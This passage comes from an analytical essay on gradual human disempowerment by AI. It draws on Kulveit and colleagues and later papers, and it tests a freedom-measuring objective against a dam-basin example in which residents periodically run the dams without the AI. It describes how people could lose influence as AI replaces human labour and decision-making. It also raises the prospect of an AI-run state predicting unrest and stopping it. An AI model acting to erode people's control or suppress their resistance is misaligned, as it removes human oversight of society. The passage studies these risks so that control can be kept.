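These remedies work only if people notice that they are losing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing power or anyone deciding that they should. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. By 2025, labour had received about 60% of US economic output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

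If AIs do the same work better or more cheaply, firms and states that keep people in charge will lose out to those that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries funded by oil. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, if the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

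Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence over society's direction. A freedom objective would probably count the first as a loss, but it could count the second as progress. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, the capability score C depends on what one person could achieve while everyone else behaves as predicted. Suppose a resident has eight private goals, any of which they are certain to achieve if they choose it, and a one in a thousand chance of deciding an election. With ζ = 2, that chance adds only a millionth to the sum, so abolishing elections would reduce the resident's power by less than a millionth of a bit. If AI-run industry doubled the number of private goals at the same time, the resident's power would rise from 3 bits to 4.

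To account for the loss, the objective would also have to score what groups could bring about if their members agreed. For example, it would have to score whether the pumping plan would change if most residents wanted a different one. The existence of a vote does not show that it would. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sketches a future in which elections continue but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend.

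The objective should also measure whether people could regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. The scale is conceptual shorthand and doesn't provide a way to measure people's influence or their ability to restore it. Residents of the basin could test that ability by running the dams without the AI for a month every few years.

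Kulveit and colleagues propose society-wide indicators, including the share of economic output that goes to AIs, the share of major company decisions that AIs make and the complexity of laws. These are only rough signs, since a law, for example, can be complex for good reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the decline until they had already given up authority, and calls for a formal framework that defines it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, suggests how small effects could build up. If people working with AIs outcompete people working alone, but produce work that reflects human values less well, a growing share of the economy and culture could move away from those values.

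Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used, so he expects open conflict and sudden reversals instead of a gradual, quiet decline. History supports him, but resistance has usually depended on people being able to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect. A freedom objective would therefore have to protect people's ability to resist, including against the AI that pursues it.

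Keeping people in charge also requires sacrifices, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the larger these are, the stronger the incentive to avoid them. Residents who run the dams themselves for a month will probably waste some water. A neighbouring valley that leaves everything to its AI would waste less and grow richer, which might tempt the basin's residents to skip the next test.
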